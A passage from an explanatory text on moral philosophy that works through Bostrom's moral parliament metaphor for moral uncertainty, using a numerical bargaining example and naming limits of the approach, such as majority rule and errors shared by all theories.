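Someone who maximises by the more likely theory chooses A. In a parliament, delegates for both theories bargain. Suppose that if they fail to agree, a lottery gives A a 60 per cent chance and C a 40 per cent chance. The lottery's expected value is 6 for the first theory's delegates and 4 for the second's, so both gain by agreeing on B.

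Bargaining also limits the influence of theories that assign enormous values. If the second theory's numbers were a million times larger, both theories' delegates would still prefer B to the lottery. Someone who instead averaged the two theories' values, weighted by each theory's probability, would switch from B to C.

Bostrom offered the parliament only as a metaphor and did not say how the delegates should vote, so the lottery supplies a voting rule. Under simple majority rule, the first theory's delegates could pass A without bargaining. Compromise can also lose value: if the first theory is true, choosing B gives up 2 units. And bargaining cannot correct an error that all the delegates share. If every theory in the parliament ignored insects, no delegate would object to a policy that harmed them. Yet Bostrom thought that if insects are sentient, a policy's effects on them might outweigh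 its effects on people.
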